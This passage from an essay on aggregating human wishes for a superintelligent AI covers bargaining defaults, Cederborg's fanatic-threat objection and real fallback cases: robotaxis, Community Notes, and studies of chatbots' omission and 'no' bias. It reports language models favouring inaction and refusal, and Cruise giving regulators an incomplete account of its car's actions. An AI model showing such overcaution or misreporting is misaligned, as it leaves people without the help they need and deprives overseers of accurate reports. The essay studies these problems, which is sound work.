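The parties to a dispute often do best by making a deal. The AI could simulate a negotiation based on people's extrapolated wishes and carry out the resulting deal. Bargaining theory, the branch of mathematics that studies these deals, starts from the "disagreement point", which is what happens if the parties fail to agree.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain why the disagreement point, the outcome if no deal is reached, is crucial. No party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal would, and a party with little to gain from a deal has a stronger bargaining position. The paper applies bargaining theory to one person's competing moral theories rather than to groups of people, and lists several candidates for the disagreement point, including a random dictator and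 "doing nothing".

A standard way to predict or choose the deal is the Nash bargaining solution. In the version that gives parties different weights, it selects the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is how good the deal is for each party, d is how good having no deal is for that party, and p is the party's weight. For ageing, let the weights be 0.7 and 0.3. Each group scores its favourite outcome 1 and its least favourite 0. Suppose there is also a compromise, such as a treatment that adds a century of life and no more, which both groups score 0.7. A deal can include a lottery over these outcomes. The same two groups, with the same wishes, then get the following results.

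| If there is no deal | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% | What bargaining produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves ageing alone | 0 | 1 | No deal, so ageing continues |
| The AI ends ageing | 1 | 0 | No deal, so ageing ends |
| A lottery with one ticket per person decides | 0.7 | 0.3 | A 60% chance of the compromise and a 40% chance of ending ageing (scores 0.82 and 0.42) |
| Each group gets its worst outcome | 0 | 0 | The compromise (0.7 each) |

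Making "the AI does nothing" the default therefore affects the bargaining, and in this dispute it gives the 30% a veto. They already have their best outcome on ageing, so they can't gain from any deal about it. The 70% could offer concessions on other matters in exchange for their consent, but they would be compensating people for giving up an advantage that came from the designers' choice of default. The people closest to death would have the weakest bargaining position, because they lose most if the talks fail.

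Other defaults favour other people. In *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), each party starts with a share of the resources in proportion to its weight. The 70% could then spend their share on a treatment for themselves, and the 30% would have to offer them something in return for not doing so. The reader who commented on Arbital suggested giving each person enough influence that they would have no reason to abandon the project. That would probably mean more influence for researchers, investors and regulators, who could do the most damage by leaving.

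### Cederborg's objection

Arbital's version of CEV draws on a bargaining scheme that Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, proposed for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In it, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. To keep a bloc with 51% from deciding everything, the delegates bargain as if the result were random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually always wins.

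This belief gives minorities something to trade. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that selfishness is right and a 10% chance that maximising everyone's happiness is. The delegates for happiness can give way on most issues in exchange for winning a few that matter greatly to them, so the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to preventing human extinction. In the ageing dispute, the 30% could give up influence on other issues in exchange for a limit on lifespans.

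But the default in this parliament is a random dictator. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) showed what a few fanatics could do with that default in the negotiation if they sincerely believed that everyone else was a heretic who deserved to suffer as much as possible.

1. The fanatics' delegates say that without a deal they will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise.
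2. The other delegates believe that these few votes create a real chance of that punishment, and for them even a tiny chance is worse than a lesser punishment for certain.
3. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, which wins, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment can be appalling, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. A more inventive AI therefore makes the fanatics more powerful.

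A reviewer of the post remarked that five people choosing between cake and a spanking would be enough to show the problem, if one of them is a sadist. The lottery gives the sadist a one-in-five chance of deciding. If cake is worth +1 to each of the others, the lottery has a negative expected value for them when a spanking is worse than −4, since at −4 they break even (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0).

More generally, if a share s of people want a hell that is B times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery's expected value for everyone else is (1 − s) − sB. This is negative when s is greater than 1/(1 + B). For B = 100, the figure in Yudkowsky's note, the threshold is just under 1%. For B = 1,000,000, it is about one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide. Smaller groups also have leverage. If B = 100 and the group is half a percent of the population, the expected value for the others is 0.995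 − 0.5 = 0.495, so they could rationally give up about half of heaven to avoid the lottery.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. Finding a replacement is harder. Cederborg notes that if the delegates no longer believe that the vote is random, any solid majority can do whatever it likes to everyone else. If the default is that the AI does nothing, the fanatics lose their threat, because no one is sent to hell when the delegates fail to agree. That is a point in favour of doing nothing, but this default also gives power to anyone who is content with how things are or would welcome a disaster already on its way. During an epidemic, a few people who wanted humankind to die out could demand large concessions in return for letting the AI stop it.

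Cederborg proposes changing which wishes count. A wish about Steve would count only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wishes about heretics fail both tests, so the fanatics could not use them as threats. Cederborg thinks that without some protection like this, every AI designed to do what a group wants is dangerous to individuals, because billions of other people would decide which wishes about Steve the AI adopts.

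The remedy works well against the fanatics and badly in the ageing dispute. Someone who wants Steve to die at 80 to make room for the young fails the test. Someone who thinks endless life would make Steve miserable passes it, and so does someone who wants to cure Steve against his will for his own good. An objector could also say the wish is about society, not Steve in particular, and the designers would have to decide whether it counts as a wish about him.

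The table compares the policies on the ageing dispute.

| Policy | What happens about ageing | When the policy works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | The AI prepares a treatment and withholds it, or offers one that people can stop taking | People decide fairly soon | People die while waiting, and the AI may have to stop others from selling a cure |
| Goertzel's Nanny | The AI helps to abolish involuntary death | Its designers chose the right goals | The objectors have no say for up to 200 years |
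| Tegmark's gatekeeper | The AI does nothing directly | A rival superintelligence is the only serious danger | It may rule out a cure for ever |
| One task first | Ageing waits for a second AI | Whoever controls the first AI hands over power | There is no date for the second AI |
| Separate territories | Some societies age and others don't | People care mainly about their own lives | Children, shared resources and objections to what happens elsewhere |
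| Lottery | Ageing ends with a probability of 70% | Both sides can tolerate losing | The losers may die, and the timetable can decide the result |
| Bargaining | It depends on what happens without a deal | Nobody gains by threatening others | Whoever chooses the default largely chooses the deal |

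## What happens when existing systems hold back by default?

Robotaxis, chatbots, and the notes that correct posts on the social network X all hold back by default in some situations. They are much less capable than a superintelligence, but people have observed the effects of these defaults and sometimes measured them.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped. But its software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision, so it began its fallback manoeuvre of pulling over. The woman was still trapped between its wheels, and it dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

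Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but here it was safer to stay still. As with the flood barriers, either choice could have counted as "doing nothing", and the car needed a correct picture of the accident to determine which was safer.

Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, leaving out the fallback maneuver, in which the car dragged her and did much of the harm. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole incident for officials but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. According to Cruise, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. People who check on an AI that has abstained would need to know everything it did while withdrawing.

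A superintelligence would be much less likely to overlook a person under a car. But its designers would still have to choose a fallback in advance, and the AI would use it mainly in unusual situations, which are the hardest to foresee.

### Robotaxis that stopped to ask

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's hundreds of robotaxis in the city turned on their hazard lights and stopped before intersections. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

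Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. Occasionally a car sends the company a request to confirm its choice. The blackout caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

Suppose Waymo's staff can answer 600 requests an hour. If 100 arrive each hour, hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises arrivals to 900 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits an hour for an answer.

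The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, which could have prevented some cars from sending requests at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a serious obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it then announced an update to let them cross dark intersections "more decisively". The threshold formula supports that change, because a car waiting in a traffic jam delays everyone behind it, whereas on an empty street it would delay only one passenger. Since waiting does more harm in a jam, the car should require less certainty before going ahead.

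Yudkowsky's young AI calls a programmer when it can't tell what people want. A programmer might easily answer one question a week, but a crisis could raise thousands in an hour. Cars with the same software are also likely to hesitate at the same time, whereas human drivers hesitate at different moments. If many hospitals and power stations relied on a single AI, its uncertainty about one question could stop them all.

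However, nobody disagreed about what either company's cars should do, since everyone wanted the woman to be safe and the streets to be clear. The two cases show what can happen when a fallback is badly chosen, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI should abstain when people's idealized wishes conflict.

### Notes that need agreement

Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts, holds back because people disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if it gets the status "Helpful".

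X originally decided whether a note was helpful by majority vote. In March 2022, it began to require that enough people "from different points of view" rate a note helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Meta uses a similar method, according to the study *Community Notes* (2025). This requirement is probably the closest thing in wide use to CEV's rule of acting only where wishes cohere.

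The algorithm uses past ratings to estimate each rater's point of view. It then separates how helpful a note is from how strongly it appeals to one side. In simplified form:

rating ≈ helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × slant of the note)

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters have viewpoint +1 and 30 have viewpoint −1. All 70 rate note A helpful (1), and all 30 rate it unhelpful (0). In the formula, a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5 fit every rating exactly, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Now suppose that 60% of each group rates note B helpful. Its helpfulness is 0.6 and its slant is zero. A ranks higher by majority vote, with 70% to B's 60%, but B ranks higher by the formula. If another thousand people with viewpoint +1 rated A helpful, its helpfulness would still be 0.5.

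**What the rule achieves.** *Community Notes* cites early research suggesting that, at least in some domains, notes with "Helpful" status tend to be accurate. Bertani and colleagues credit the 2022 change with reducing polarization. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that displayed notes reduce how much people engage with false posts and spread them. A majority vote would have let the side with more raters put its notes on the other side's posts.

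X never shows most Community Notes to the public. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health-related posts and found that 87.9% never got enough votes to leave "Needs More Ratings" status. The remaining 12.1% include notes that raters judged unhelpful, so readers saw an even smaller share. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the proportion of notes that become "Helpful" has broadly declined since May 2024. It warns that volunteers may stop writing if most of their notes go unpublished.

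A superintelligence following CEV would not necessarily abstain on 88% of matters. X leaves a note unpublished both when raters disagree about it and when too few people have rated it, but CEV would extrapolate everybody, so it would have no shortage of raters. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how much harm the rule allows, because some of the unpublished notes were surely wrong or partisan.

### How long agreement takes

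Even successful notes often arrive late. In the health sample, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the median time from the note to a verdict was another 7.2 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), which studied Community Notes more generally, found that helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 to reach that status, so a minority took very long. Notes that volunteers wrote longer after the post took more time to succeed and succeeded less often.

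Suppose a false post gets half its views in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. If writing and rating the note each took the median time, the note would appear after 17.6 hours, when the post already had about 87% of its views. If an AI wrote the note immediately, rating would still take 7.2 hours, and the post would get about 56% of its views before the note appeared.

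*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies notes that an AI drafts and people help improve. It assesses them with X's algorithm, so although the AI writes faster, the notes still have to satisfy raters who usually disagree.

A superintelligence that could predict everyone's ratings could avoid nearly all of this delay, but it would still be unable to act if it predicted that people would disagree. The delays are therefore better evidence about designs that keep options open until living people decide. Those designs must wait for people to read, argue and vote, and an epidemic could spread a long way in 17.6 hours.

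### When agreement disappears

X recalculates the status of notes every hour, so a note can lose its helpful status after the public has seen it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the note can return to "Needs More Ratings" or become "Not Helpful" as new ratings come in. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* followed 6,757 posts for 48 hours after each first got a helpful note. About 79% kept one throughout, and the other 21% changed at least once more, typically after about 15 hours. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) links the instability to a small group of very active raters.

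These changes did little damage on X. Over the 48 hours, 93.4% of the views of these posts happened while a helpful note was attached. If a note disappears, readers see the post as it appeared before the note was added.

An AI that people relied on could not withdraw so harmlessly. If it checked for agreement every hour and acted only while support was above a threshold, it could repeatedly start and stop a vaccination campaign. A designer could set a lower threshold for stopping than for starting, so that the AI might, for example, start at 80% support and stop only below 60%. That would add some of the inertia Yudkowsky complained about, but it would spare people the sudden reversals.

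Extrapolated wishes may be more stable than ratings, though nobody can check that yet. They are supposed to reflect long thought, and a few very active people could not sway them by voting more often.

The stakes are also lower for X than for a superintelligence. A note leaves the post up, and X can remove the note within the hour, so the threshold formula would normally set a low bar for adding one. X has a good reason for a high bar anyway, because people on both sides are more likely to trust notes that both sides accept. A superintelligence would need that trust at least as much, but people would die if it withheld a good vaccine, whereas withholding a good note leaves a false post uncorrected.

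### Chatbots that prefer inaction

Designers may also unintentionally build an AI that favours inaction. Many people judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction, a tendency psychologists call "omission bias". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether chatbots have it too.

Researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to four language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to expose unethical practices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

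The same people and models also faced nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to stay in a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when they could do so by doing nothing, such as by staying in the job.

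The models were also biased towards the word "no". This is easy to confuse with omission bias, because "no" is also the inactive answer to "Should I do this?" The researchers separated the two by rewording questions. In one experiment, they adapted posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked about both doing something and not doing it. A consistent judge should reverse the answer when the question is reversed. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. Both biases had also appeared in an experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas.

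The biases seem to come from the way companies turn a language model into a chatbot. The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the original model, the chatbot, and a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases. Maier attributes them to efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. This is a worry for any plan to train an AI on people's approval, since people may approve of each cautious answer without noticing that the AI is cautious in both directions.

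### A test on newer models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is suffering. In the first version, your friend will kill it painlessly if you ask. In the second, your friend is about to kill it and will go ahead unless you intervene. The answers to the two versions can combine in four ways.

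| Ask your friend to kill the deer? | Stop your friend from killing it? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | It goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | It suffers the first time and dies the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | It dies the first time and suffers the second | Action bias |

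Eight models showed omission bias in 30% of the pairs on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Five others ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Grok 4.3 at 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. A low score does not always mean good judgment. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, also chose to act in both versions of a pair 23% of the time. The test had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether these models are more biased than people.

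Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs of dilemmas as five different moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the pairs where at least two of the philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The average omission bias was about 17% on a random sample of all 657 pairs, compared with 30% on the selected ones. It also rose with the number of different answers the five philosophers gave. The models tended to choose inaction more often when moral theories conflicted, without being told to. However, they may find those dilemmas harder, and the disagreement was between simulated philosophers rather than real people.

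Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut average omission bias from 30% to 14% but raised action bias from 6% to 14%. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised omission bias to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that initially prefers inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that preference. Similarly, an abstaining AI might hold back first and then look for disagreement to justify doing so.

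### How far to trust these tests

Someone who answers "no" to both questions about the deer isn't necessarily confused. They may think that ordering a killing needs more justification than allowing one, and that they shouldn't interfere with their friend. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. The bias towards "no" is a clearer fault, because it makes a model's advice depend on how somebody words the question.

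Models' answers to moral questions are also fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Lee and colleagues' paired questions guard against some of these problems, but not all.

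Not every model prefers inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models by asking each 1,000 times whether to pull the lever and divert a runaway trolley. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time and refused to answer 33.1% of the time.

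Lee and colleagues told the models not to refuse, abstain or hedge. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes declined to answer, and the researchers then asked them to choose one of the options. These tests measure which option a model picks when it has to pick one, so an AI that was free to abstain might hold back more often.

A superintelligence might not inherit these biases. In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1, where the rate was 49% in the small version and 11% in the large one. They don't claim that this pattern holds generally, and none of the models they tested is among the strongest available in October 2026. Answering test questions, such as those about a deer, is also very different from running a country's hospitals.

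Still, a similar bias in the method of extrapolation could do a lot of damage. Suppose that 70% of extrapolated humankind wants to end ageing, but the AI's model of people wrongly turns 20 percentage points of "yes" answers into "no". If the question is "Should the AI end ageing?", the AI predicts 50% yes and abstains. If the question is "Should the AI let ageing continue?", it predicts 10% yes instead of the true 30%, concludes that 90% of people want to end ageing, and may go ahead. The designers could ask both questions and average the two estimates of support for ending ageing, which gives (50 + 90) / 2 = 70%. That correction works only if the bias is equally strong for both questions.
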